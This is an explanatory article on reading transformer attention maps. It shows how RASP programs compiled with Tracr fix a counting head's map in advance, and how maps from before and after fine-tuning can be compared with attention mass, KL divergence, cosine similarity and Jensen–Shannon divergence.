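# Attention maps before and after fine-tuning: checking whether a trained transformer still runs its compiled program

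## What is an attention map, and what can fine-tuning change in it?

An attention map is a grid of numbers that shows, for one input, how strongly each position in a sequence draws on every other position inside one part of a transformer. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, move information from one word to another in their attention layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and included attention maps from its own models. Some of the maps seemed to follow the grammar of the sentence.

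Nobody knows what an attention map from an ordinary model should look like. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by starting with small transformers whose weights were compiled from a program, using a language called RASP and a compiler called Tracr. The program determines the correct map in advance. They then trained these models further on a new task and compared the maps from before and after. How much this comparison can show depends on what the numbers in a map represent, what they leave out, and which changes in the model can alter them.

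### Tokens, blocks and heads

A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or, in small experimental models, single letters. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's place in the sequence. Each position then carries its own vector through the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel between layers. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. That result stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

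A block is one attention layer followed by one feed-forward network, or MLP. Blocks are numbered from 0. The attention layer moves information between positions in the sequence. It contains one or more heads, which run in parallel, each with its own map, and each head adds its output to the stream. The MLP works on each position separately, so it can transform the information already at a position but can't bring in information from other positions.

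The number of maps grows quickly with the size of the model. The compiled models that Jain and colleagues used have three blocks with one head each, so one input gives three maps. The story-writing language models in the same work have 12 layers of 12 heads, which give 144 maps for one story, and these models are still tiny by current standards. Some recent models also have attention layers that produce no such map. Qwen3.5-4B is one of three models that Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned in *KV-Cache Patching*. Of its 32 attention layers, 24 use a linear variant, which keeps a running state of fixed size instead of a separate weight for every earlier position.

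### One row, worked by hand

For each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query stands for what this position is looking for, the key for what a position has to offer a query, and the value for the content it hands over. The first two produce the map:

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k)

Here Q holds all the queries and K all the keys, one row per position, and d_k is the number of entries in each query or key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. For each row of scores, the softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive numbers that sum to 1.

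For the three-letter sequence c, a, b, with d_k = 4, we can compute the last row of the attention map as follows. If b has the query (2, 0, 2, 0), and the keys for c, a and b are (0, 1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1), the dot products are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √4 = 2 gives scores of 0, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the row 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so b puts about two thirds of its attention on a.

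The scores are divided by √d_k to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so vectors with more entries tend to give larger scores. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores make the softmax's gradients nearly vanish, which stalls learning. Their model used keys with 64 entries, so it divided every score by 8.

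Because each row must sum to 1, raising one position's weight leaves less for the others. Suppose training raises the b's score from 1 to 2 and leaves the other two scores alone. The row becomes 0.06, 0.47 and 0.47, and the a has lost nearly a third of its weight although its own score did not change. Adding the same amount to all three scores, however, leaves the row unchanged. So a drop in weight between two maps does not by itself show that the match between that query and that key got worse. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which traces attention scores back to the contents of the residual stream, faces the same difficulty, because explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to the others.

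### Where a head reads, and what it carries away

The values play no part in computing an attention map. The head uses each row of the map to take a weighted sum of the values, and another weight matrix, the output matrix, writes the result into the residual stream of the attending position. Elhage and colleagues therefore split the head into a query-key half, which determines where to read, and a value-output half, which determines what gets carried over and in what form. The two halves have separate weights, and the map records only where the head reads.

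In the example, suppose each value is a single number: 10 for the a and 0 for the other two letters. The attention output at the b is then 0.67 × 10, or about 6.7. If training changes the a's value to −10, that output becomes about −6.7. The rest of the network receives the opposite signal, even though the attention map is exactly the same.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show that the split is principled. Suppose a model is run once to record every attention map, then run again with the recorded maps in place of freshly computed ones. In the simplified models they study, which have no MLPs, the second run's output is a linear function of the tokens. The frozen maps fix how much each head reads from each position, and the value-output weights determine what it passes on. Editing those weights in a one-layer model would change its outputs but not its attention maps. In a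 deeper model, the edit could also change the maps in later layers, because later heads read the output of earlier ones.

### Reading the plot

In the plots that Jain and colleagues publish, the attending tokens run along the vertical axis and the attended tokens along the horizontal axis. Each row shows how one position distributes its attention, which adds up to 1. Each column shows how much attention one token receives from each position, and has no fixed total. A token's column is blank if every position ignores it and appears as a vertical stripe if every position attends to it. Stripes are therefore the pattern to look for when a head is supposed to find all the a's. A line along the diagonal means that each position attends to itself, and a line one step to the left of it means that each position attends to its predecessor. Jain and colleagues caution that heavy attention to a token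 signals its influence on the task only "in a crude sense".

Most language models also apply a causal mask, which stops a position from reading anything that comes after it. They need one because they learn by predicting the next token, and a model that could look ahead would simply copy the answer. In practice the mask sets the forbidden scores to minus infinity before the softmax, so that their weights come out as exactly 0. Here is the whole map for c, a, b with a mask in place:

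| Attending token | to c | to a | to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| b | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The first row is 1.00 because the c can attend only to itself. For the second row, suppose the a's scores were 1, 1 and 3. The mask excludes the b, which would otherwise get 0.79 of the weight, so the c and the a get 0.50 each. The third row is the one worked out above, and the mask doesn't change it because no position comes later.

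The empty upper-right triangle common in language models' attention maps need not appear in a compiled model's. The models in the main text of *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) have no causal mask, though the compiler can add one on request. Without a mask, any position can read from any other, so an empty triangle reflects what the head selects.

### What fine-tuning does to the weights

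Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset and for a narrower purpose. Jain and colleagues use the term only for training at a low learning rate, often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the average rate in the original training.

The learning rate sets how far each step of training moves the weights. In the simplest version, the new weight is the old weight minus the learning rate times the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error grows as that weight grows. With a gradient of 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1 shifts the weight by 0.05, and a rate of 0.0001 shifts it by 0.00005. Many small steps in one direction can add up, but over a fixed number of steps a low rate tends to keep a model close to where it began. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their compiled models for 10,000 steps at learning rates of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. They label these from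 "large" to "very small" relative to common practice with the same training method. A compiled model never had an original training run, so it has no earlier rate to compare them with.

A small change in the model's weights can also be invisible in the map. The ratio between two attention weights in a row is e raised to the difference between their scores. If the a's score is 10 points higher than the b's, the a gets about 22,000 times the weight. If the lead falls to 8, the a still gets about 3,000 times the weight, and the two maps look identical on a plot. Fine-tuning may therefore have moved the head some way towards the b's without visibly changing the map. This matters more when the scores start far apart, and there is good reason to design a compiler that sets them far apart, since that makes the maps crisp.

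### Two routes to a different map

The score that position i gives to position j, before the softmax, has a compact form:

score(i, j) = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ

Here x_i and x_j are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and W_QK is the product of the query and key matrices, divided by √d_k. Some designs also incorporate position at this point, by a fixed rule. On a given input, fine-tuning can therefore change a map by altering the head's query-key weights or the residual stream vectors the head receives.

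Fine-tuning can also change a head's attention map by changing the head's input. For example, an early MLP might write a flag at every position holding an a, and a head in the next block might read from flagged positions. If fine-tuning teaches the MLP to flag the b's instead, the head's map shifts to the b's even though the head's weights stay the same. The plot could look the same if the head itself had learned to look for b's directly. A changed map in block 0 has fewer possible causes because there is no earlier block, so only the head's own weights or the initial token and position vectors can be responsible.

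Trained models have this kind of dependence. In a two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, some second-layer heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. They can do this only because a first-layer head has already written information about the preceding token into each position. If that first-layer head is damaged, the later heads lose this attention pattern even though their own weights haven't changed. An earlier layer's output affects a later head's map only through the queries and keys. Any effect it has through the values changes the head's output but not its map.

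There is some evidence that fine-tuning also works through altered inputs in larger models. Loos and Eberle gave the original model the keys and values that a fine-tuned model had computed for a prompt, then had it generate the answer with its own weights. Habits such as always replying in German largely transferred, but skills such as extracting structured records from text mostly did not. So for the habits, much of the change was in how the fine-tuned model processed the prompt. However, the experiment does not show whether the keys differed because fine-tuning changed the key weights or because it changed the residual stream. It also copied the values along with the keys, so it does not isolate the effect of the keys.

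Ordinary fine-tuning can change a map by both routes at once. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compares maps before and after training in four language models, all trained with every parameter updated. The comparison can measure how far each head's map moved, but there is no independent record of where the head was supposed to read. A compiled model comes with that record. If its program makes a layer read from the a's, and fine-tuning then rewards the model for counting b's, we can check whether the layer still reads from the a's.

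## How does a compiled program fix the map in advance?

A program written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, determines where a head should read. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed the language in *Thinking Like Transformers* so that a transformer can compute any program written in it. Its data are either sequences as long as the input or square grids with one row and one column for each position. A transformer has the same restriction because it keeps one vector per position and compares positions in pairs. A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, so the number of times a RASP program repeats a step can't depend on the input.

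The example from here on is the string BOS c a b a d b a, where BOS marks the start of the sequence. Three of the seven letters are a's.

### Select, aggregate and selector_width

Every RASP program starts from two sequences, `tokens`, which holds the letters, and `indices`, which holds their positions. Ignoring BOS for now, the seven letters have indices 0 to 6. A program can transform a sequence one position at a time. For example, comparing each token with the letter a gives 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Such operations correspond to the MLPs.

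A program moves information between positions with `select` and `aggregate`. The `select` operation takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison such as "equals" or "is less than", and produces a selector, which is a grid of ones and zeros. The cell in row i and column j holds a 1 if the key at position j and the query at position i satisfy the comparison. If `tokens` supplies both the keys and the queries and the comparison is "equals", each letter selects every copy of itself. The row for the first b has a 1 under each of the two b's and zeros elsewhere.

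The `aggregate` operation takes a selector and a sequence of values, and gives each position the average of the values at the positions it selects. If the values are the indices, each b in the example receives (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5. Every selected position counts equally in this average, so RASP has no equivalent of the uneven row worked out earlier, with 0.67 on one token and 0.24 on another.

The third operation, `selector_width`, counts the ones in each row of a selector. For the selector that matches identical letters, it gives 1, 3, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, which is how often each letter occurs in the string.

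Counting is harder for an attention head than it sounds, because a head can only average. If every a had the value 1, a head that selected all the a's would output 1 whether there were three of them or thirty. Weiss and colleagues solve this with a neutral position that every row selects in addition to its proper targets. The neutral position has the value 1 and all others have the value 0. If a row selects w proper targets, the average is

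x = 1 / (1 + w)

and a second step, working on each position separately, recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. With three a's selected, x is 0.25 and w is 3.

BOS is a convenient neutral position because it is never one of the things to count. Without it, the program has to use the first letter as the neutral position, and then needs a second selector to check whether that letter should also be counted. With BOS, the program needs one fewer head, and readers don't have to combine two attention maps.

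### The counter program

Jain and colleagues print the program that they compiled to count a's. With the variables renamed, it runs as follows:

```
mark   = (tokens == "a")
pick   = select(mark, indices, ==)
count  = selector_width(pick)
same   = select(indices, indices, ==)
output = aggregate(same, count)
```

The first line marks each a with 1 and every other letter with 0. The last two lines have each position select itself and copy its own count, which changes nothing. The second line creates the selector that matters. Its queries are the indices, so the program compares each letter's mark with the attending position's index. A comment in the original listing instead describes this step as selecting the tokens whose value is 1.

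The marks are only ever 0 or 1, while the indices keep rising. The position with index 0 therefore selects every letter marked 0, which means all the letters that are not a's. The position with index 1 selects every letter marked 1, which means the a's. From index 2 onwards no mark can equal the index, and those positions select nothing. In the example, the selector looks like this:

| Attending letter | Index | Letters selected | Count |
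|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0 | c, b, d, b | 4 |
| a | 1 | a, a, a | 3 |
| b, a, d, b, a | 2 to 6 | none | 0 |

The program outputs 4, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, so the number of a's appears only at the second letter. RASP allows this, since whoever uses the output may look at chosen positions and ignore the rest. The second letter in the example happens to be an a, but its row would still select the a's if that letter were an f, because its index would still be 1. The other two a's select nothing.

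A more obvious way to write the counter is to replace `indices` in the second line with a constant sequence of 1s. Every position would then select the a's and output the count of 3, and the plot would show a vertical stripe under each a. With the printed program, the plot should instead show a single row with entries under the a's.

Jain and colleagues describe the compiled model's map in both ways. In their main text, they write that all tokens attend only to the a's, which fits the constant version. But in the appendix, in the caption of the detailed plot of block 1, they write that the second token in the sequence attends to the a's. The caption is more specific and matches the listing, so the single row is the better standard for the comparison.

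The caption also helps confirm that `select` takes the keys first and the queries second. If the order were reversed, the same line would make every "a" attend to the second letter and every other letter attend to the first. The plot would then have entries in two columns, and the second letter would receive attention from the a's instead of attending to them.

### From the program to the weights

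Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a task needs, then trained transformers of that size. RASP alone does not produce a working model, but Tracr compiles a RASP program into one by writing the weights directly. Lindner and colleagues divide this compilation into six steps.

Tracr first traces the program into a graph that starts from `tokens` and `indices` and ends at the output. Each operation becomes a node, with links from the operations whose results it uses. The compiler then works out which values each node could produce. It can do this because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite and nothing in the program is random. For the counter, the vocabulary is nominally the first nine letters of the alphabet, the marks can be 0 or 1, and the counts run from 0 up to the maximum length. The list for each node includes every value that can occur, and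 may include some that never do.

The third step turns each node into part of a network. An operation on single positions becomes an MLP, which acts as a lookup table if its inputs and outputs are categories. For example, the MLP for `mark` returns 1 for the letter a and 0 for the other letters. A selector becomes the query-key matrix of an attention head, which determines where the head reads. The corresponding `aggregate` becomes the head's value-output matrix, which determines what the head carries over.

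The matrix for the counter's main selector is simple enough to write out. Tracr stores a category as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the slot for the current value and 0 in all the others. An index of 1, for example, puts a 1 in the second of the index slots. The selector needs only a table of which index should match which mark:

| Index of the attending position | Letter marked 0 | Letter marked 1 |
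|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 or higher | 0 | 0 |

The head multiplies a query by this matrix and then by a key. Because both vectors are one-hot, the resulting score is the value of a single cell. The 1 in the middle row is all that makes the head attend to the a's.

The compiler then adds a term that gives BOS the same fixed score at every attending position. For an ordinary `aggregate`, this score is 0.5, between the 1 of a selected token and the 0 of an unselected one, so, as Lindner and colleagues explain, BOS receives attention only if no other token is selected. The fallback is necessary because a RASP selector can have a row of zeros, but a softmax can't produce one. Without this fallback, a row of equal scores would make the softmax spread attention evenly over the whole sequence, as if the position had selected everything. For `selector_width`, BOS has to be part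 of every row, so its score is 1, the same as a selected token's.

Finally, Tracr multiplies all the scores by 100. A selected letter then scores 100 points higher than an unselected one, so the ratio of their weights is e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. In the resulting map, the unselected tokens have weights of practically 0 and the selected ones share the row equally. Fine-tuning could therefore change the scores a great deal, for example by cutting the a's lead over the b's from 100 points to 50, without visibly changing the plot.

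The fourth step assigns the pieces to layers. The compiler finds the longest chain of operations leading from the input to each node, which gives a layer where all the node's inputs are ready. It then tries to combine pieces that can run in parallel. This method always gives a correct arrangement, though not always the smallest one. Because each block has to begin with an attention layer and end with an MLP, some layers have nothing to do. The counter occupies three blocks:

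| Block | Attention layer | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing to do | marks the a's with 1 and the other letters with 0 |
| 1 | selects letters by mark and index, and outputs the weight on BOS | converts that weight into a count |
| 2 | has each position read its own count | nothing to do |

The marks have to exist before a head can select by them, so the main selector can't go in block 0. This agrees with Jain and colleagues' plot of attention to the a's, which they label block 1, counting from 0. Their other compiled program, which finds the k-th largest letter in a string, also has three blocks.

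In the fifth step, Tracr lays out the residual stream, giving each operation's result its own set of slots. Up to this point, the compiler has worked in an intermediate language called Craft, in which each slot has a label such as "this token is an a". The sixth step replaces the labels with plain numbers. It merges the pieces that share a layer, splits the query-key matrix into query and key weights and the value-output matrix into value and output weights, and adjusts the shapes to fit a standard transformer.

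### The predicted map

To write down block 1's map for the example, we only still need to know how positions are numbered. Weiss and colleagues treat the marker as an ordinary first position, so it has index 0 and the first letter has index 1. Tracr gives the marker, BOS, no index and starts at 0 with the first letter. In Lindner and colleagues' worked example, BOS x a c x, the a therefore has index 1, although it is the third item. The difference matters here because under Weiss and colleagues' numbering, the row that selects the a's would belong to the first letter instead of the second.

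With Tracr's numbering, the map is:

| Attending token | to BOS | to c | to a | to b | to a | to d | to b | to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c (index 0) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| a (index 1) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| b (index 2) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a (index 3) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
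| d (index 4) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b (index 5) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a (index 6) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The row with index 1 selects three a's and BOS, so each gets a quarter of the attention. The row above it selects four letters and BOS, so each gets a fifth. In the remaining rows, BOS is the only token with a high score, so it gets all of the attention.

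The caption's "second token" fits this map if it means the second letter, not counting the start marker. That is the natural reading, but the wording doesn't settle it. A sample input that Jain and colleagues print for the task opens with a dollar sign, which is also the start-of-sequence marker in another of their datasets. If the caption counts that sign as the first token, the second token is the first letter. Under Tracr's numbering, that letter would attend to everything except the a's, and the plot would not match the program.

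The same sample suggests how the map would look at a realistic length. It has 46 letters, six of which are a's. In the row with index 1, BOS and the six a's would each get 1/7, or about 0.14. In the row with index 0, BOS and the 40 other letters would each get only about 0.02, so on a plot with one colour scale that row would be faint and easy to miss. The most conspicuous feature would be the column under BOS, where nearly every row would have the value 1.00. That column shows only that those rows had nothing to select.

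The head's output at the second letter is its attention weight on BOS, 0.25, because only BOS has a nonzero value. The a's affect this output only by taking attention away from BOS, so more a's make it smaller. The MLP in block 1 then turns 0.25 into 3 by dividing the possible inputs into intervals and assigning a count to each, which is why the compiler needed a list of possible counts in its second step. The intervals narrow quickly as the count rises. Counts of 3 and 4 correspond to inputs of 0.25 and 0.20, but counts of 40 and 41 correspond to 0.0244 and 0.0238.

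The program also fixes the maps for the other two blocks. In block 2, each position attends only to itself, so the map has 1.00s along the diagonal. Block 0's head has no selector. If its weights are all 0, its scores are too, and the softmax gives each of the eight tokens 0.125 in every row. This uniform attention would have no effect on the model, because the head's values would also be 0.

This would not work with a causal mask, because the second letter has to attend to a's that come after it. In the example, it could attend only to BOS, the c and itself, so the weight on BOS would be 0.5 and the count would be 1. Lindner and colleagues warn that programs generally need rewriting to run correctly with a mask.

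### Why these maps are easy to read

Some of the clarity comes from having one head in each attention layer. Each block then has a single map, so there is no need to work out which of several heads performs a step or whether two of them share it. Tracr also keeps a strict correspondence between selectors and heads. In the original RASP, a programmer can join two selectors with "or", so that a position attends to any token that satisfies either condition. Tracr generally does not allow this because of the softmax. Adding the two selectors' scores would give 2 to a token that satisfies both conditions and 1 to a token that satisfies only one. After multiplication by 100, the scores would differ by 100, and the token that satisfies both would take nearly all the attention. The head would then effectively compute "and" whenever such a token existed. A programmer who needs such a combination has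 to build it in an earlier MLP, so that the head still makes one simple comparison.

The models also have no layer normalisation, which in most transformers rescales the vector at each position before a layer reads it. Because the scale depends on the whole vector, normalisation could let a change in one part of the residual stream alter how strongly a head responds to another part, even if the head does not use the information that changed. In a compiled model, a mark that the first MLP writes as 1 still has the value 1 when the head in block 1 reads it.

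Tracr also reserves each set of slots in the residual stream for one result throughout the network, even in layers that never use it. The main head of the counter reads only the indices, the marks and the two slots for the BOS term, so its map can change only if its own weights change or if something writes into those slots. This layout wastes space. In one small model that Lindner and colleagues describe, 12 of the residual stream's 14 dimensions only hold the input. They also point out that rotating the axes would be enough to disguise the layout. The attention maps would stay exactly the same if the weights were rotated to match, so the separate slots help more with explaining what produced a map than with drawing it.

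For these reasons, compiled models are unusually easy to interpret, and Lindner and colleagues regard success on them as a minimum requirement for an interpretability method. Their artificial neatness is useful, however, for comparing attention maps before and after training. Every row of a compiled map is either a set of equal weights or a single 1.00, so if a row has clearly unequal weights after fine-tuning, the training must have produced them.

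We can also use the program to derive the attention map that a complete switch to the new task would produce. If we replace the a in the counter's first line with a b, the row with index 1 selects the two b's instead of the three a's. BOS and each b then get one third of the attention, the a's get none, and the count is 2. The head's query-key matrix is the same in both versions. Only the lookup table in block 0's MLP differs, so a complete switch could change block 1's map entirely by changing the head's input.

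## How are maps from before and after training compared?

A researcher compares the maps by running both models on the same strings and subtracting one model's attention weights from the other's. It is harder to summarize thousands of maps in a few numbers without losing the change that matters, and a measure that works well on one kind of head can fail badly on another.

### Extracting and drawing the maps

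The researcher runs a fixed set of strings through the original model and the fine-tuned one, without further training, and records the attention weights of the chosen block and head. For the counter, this is block 1, whose only head selects the a's. Both models have to receive identical tokens, because a map has one row and one column for each token.

Saving the scores from before the softmax is also useful, because they would show a drop in the a's 100-point lead over the b's long before the attention weights did. The comparison should use that lead rather than the scores themselves.

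TransformerLens, an open-source library for inspecting language models, can cache a model's internal values while the model runs. It stores block 0's attention weights as `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` and names those of other blocks the same way. A full cache uses a lot of memory, but TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a filter that keeps only the values a user asks for. Earlier versions of the library reimplemented every model design, and any difference from the original could introduce bugs. Version 3 wraps the original code instead, which reduces the risk of recording a map that the real model never computed. Tracr writes its models for a different framework, JAX, so a researcher has to copy the compiled weights across before using the library on them.

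The other common route is Hugging Face's Transformers library. According to the *Transformers documentation*, a model called with `output_attentions=True` returns one array per layer, containing the weights of every head after the softmax. The basic method of computing attention builds the whole matrix in memory, while faster methods rearrange the calculation to save time, according to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*. The faster methods may therefore have no complete map to return. Loading both models with `attn_implementation="eager"` selects the basic method.

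Any heat-map function can plot the attention maps, and the CircuitsVis library makes interactive versions. The two maps are best shown side by side on the same colour scale, ideally with a third panel showing the attention weights after training minus those before. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) contains such difference maps, though they compare runs with and without an artificial injection instead of models before and after training. Red marks an increase and blue a decrease. Each panel has its own colour scale, which makes the pattern within it easier to see, but a dark cell in one panel can represent a smaller change than a pale cell in another.

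*Attention Flows* (2020) presents an interactive tool for this comparison. A user can select a word and see what it attends to in BERT, an early language model from Google, before and after fine-tuning. In one example the user selects "said" in a pair of sentences, and in the fine-tuned model it attends to what the person said in both. This is a good way to find a hypothesis, but testing it takes many more inputs and a way to summarise them, because the word was chosen for being interesting.

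### Why averaging the cells fails

The obvious way to summarize a head's attention maps is to average each cell over all the strings. This works if the head's pattern depends only on position. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scores "identity heads", which attend from each token to itself, by averaging the diagonal of the map over 128 random sequences. The counter's block 2 could be scored the same way, because every position there attends to itself regardless of the letters.

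Averaging block 1's maps over several strings hides the fact that, among the letters, the head attends only to a's, because the a's are in different positions in each string. In BOS c a b a d b a, the second letter's row puts 0.25 on BOS and 0.25 on each a, at letter indices 1, 3 and 6. If the next string is BOS a f c d a a b, the a's are at indices 0, 4 and 5. The average of the two rows has 0.25 on BOS and 0.125 on six of the seven letters.

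Averaging over more strings makes the problem worse. Jain and colleagues drew the letters for their fine-tuning data uniformly at random, so a's and b's are equally likely at every position. Over enough strings, a model that attends only to a's and a model that attends only to b's have the same average map, so averaging would erase the difference that the experiment is meant to detect.

The solution is to group the columns by letter before averaging. The attention mass that row i gives to the a's is the sum of its weights on all the a's in that string:

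mass_i(a) = Σ A_ij, over every position j that holds an a

Both strings above give an a-mass of 0.75 and a b-mass of 0, so the averages are also 0.75 and 0. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) uses a similar method for heads that respond to repeated tokens. Its score is the average weight in the relevant cells, which are found by a rule in each random sequence because their positions depend on where the tokens repeat.

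The choice of row also matters, because only the row with index 1 reads the a's. The index-0 row reads all the other letters and has a b-mass of 0.40 in the first example string. Averaged over all eight rows, the compiled map has an a-mass of 0.09 and a b-mass of 0.05. These averages make the model's preference for a's look weak, although it is perfect.

With a compiled model, we can use the program's selector to choose which cells of the attention map to measure. For each row, we add up the weights wherever the selector has a 1, together with the weight on BOS. This sum is 1.00 in every row of the compiled map, so any shortfall after fine-tuning is attention to cells that the original program does not use.

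Researchers who study ordinary models have to write their own grid of ones and zeros. *Naturalness of Attention* (2023), which studies models of computer code, marks the pairs of tokens related in the program's syntax, then reports what share of the attention weights above 0.3 connect marked pairs. A 0.3 cut-off would be a mistake for the counter. The three a's get 0.25 each, so the cut-off would remove the whole row that does the counting and keep all the 1.00s on BOS.

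BOS also complicates the comparison because many language models put a large share of their attention on the first token regardless of the text, making it an "attention sink". In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) studied a language model fine-tuned to rank search results. They defined categories of token pairs, such as a word in a document attending to a word in the query. To exclude the sink, they divided each head's attention within a category by all its attention that did not go to the first token. They averaged this share over 1,000 pairs of queries and relevant documents, then subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.

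Leaving out the first token (BOS) makes sense if it only absorbs spare attention. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) goes further and discards any head whose weight on the first token rises for every query between two stages of training. But in the counter, the model computes its answer from the weight on BOS, so any summary needs a separate column for that weight.

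The opposite approach, tracking only the first token, works no better here. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) defines a sink ratio, the average weight that all positions give to the first token. The compiled map for the example string has a sink ratio of 0.81, and the ratio would be the same if the program counted b's instead.

### Measuring the distance between two maps

Measuring attention mass requires choosing which tokens matter. Other measures avoid this choice by comparing whole rows of the attention map. They are popular for ordinary language models because nobody knows the correct map for those models.

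Because each row of a map sums to 1, we can treat it as a probability distribution. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far one distribution P is from another distribution Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P_j ln(P_j / Q_j)

The result is 0 if the two rows are identical, and it has no upper limit. Li and colleagues use the row from before fine-tuning as P and the row from after it as Q. For head h in layer ℓ, they average over rows and then over inputs:

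Δ(ℓ, h) = (1/n) Σ_k (1/d_k) Σ_i KL(before_i ‖ after_i)

Here n is the number of inputs, k indexes the inputs, d_k is the number of tokens in input k, and i indexes the rows. Averaging over each input's rows first gives long and short texts equal weight. Li and colleagues then average over all the heads in each layer to get a single figure for it.

Cosine similarity treats each map as one long list of numbers. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the total by both lists' lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Identical maps score 1, and maps with no attended cells in common score 0. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) compared each of BERT's heads with its fine-tuned version this way and averaged the results over a validation set.

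### Three outcomes for one row

The row with index 1 in BOS c a b a d b a illustrates how the measures behave under three possible results of fine-tuning on counting b's. The row may stay as compiled. It may attend to both letters equally, giving BOS, the three a's and the two b's 1/6 each. Or it may switch from the a's to the b's, giving BOS and the two b's 1/3 each. As in the compiled model, tokens the row does not attend to score 100 points below the others.

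| Measure | Unchanged | Both letters | Only b's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on the a's | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Mass on the b's | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Mass on BOS | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Mass on the original selector's positions and BOS | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| KL(before ‖ after) | 0 | 0.41 | 74.7 |
| KL(after ‖ before) | 0 | 32.9 | 67.0 |
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.29 |

The 0.41 comes from the four tokens whose weight fell from 1/4 to 1/6. Each contributes 0.25 × ln(1.5), for a total of ln(1.5), or about 0.41. The two b's contribute almost nothing, because the formula multiplies by the old weight, which was practically 0 for them.

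In this direction, KL depends on the b's only through the attention they take from other tokens. If the row had started to attend to the c and the d instead of the two b's, KL would still be 0.41 and the cosine 0.82. Both measure how much a row has changed, but not which letter the head now attends to. An experiment about counting b's needs that information, which the b-mass provides.

Swapping the two rows in the formula gives a very different result. KL(after ‖ before) is 32.9 for the row that attends to both letters, because the b's now have real weight in places where the original row had almost none. KL(before ‖ after) increases only a little when a head adds new targets but a lot when it drops old ones, whereas KL(after ‖ before) increases most when the head adds new targets. A KL figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states the direction.

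The KL of 74.7 for the row that reads only b's also needs caution, because most of it comes from the 100-point gap in the scores. With a 10-point gap, each a would have a weight of about 0.00002, so the plot would look the same, but KL would be 7.2. If the computer rounds the tiny weights to 0, KL becomes infinite. A common remedy is to replace zeros with a very small constant, but then the constant determines the answer. Here, a constant of 10⁻⁸ gives 12.7 and one of 10⁻¹² gives 19.6.

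Such large values can also dominate an average. Suppose that one string in a hundred produced a complete switch in this row and the other 99 produced no change. The mean KL would be 0.75, higher than the 0.41 we would get if the row read both letters on every string. It helps to report the median as well, or to plot the distribution.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each row with the average of the two rows and takes the mean of the two results. Unlike with KL, the order of the rows doesn't matter and the value can't exceed ln(2), or about 0.69. The row that attends to both letters has a divergence of 0.13, and the row that attends only to b's has a divergence of 0.49. *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020) used a similarity measure based on this divergence to compare pre-trained models with their fine-tuned versions. Like KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence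 doesn't show which tokens gained attention.

Averaging over rows can make a real change look negligible. If only the index-1 row changes, so that it now attends to both letters, the average KL over the eight rows is 0.05. In Jain and colleagues' 46-letter sample string, which has six a's and ten b's, the same change would give a KL of 0.89 in that row and 0.02 on average. The counter doesn't need averaging over heads, but in a larger model this would lower the figure further.

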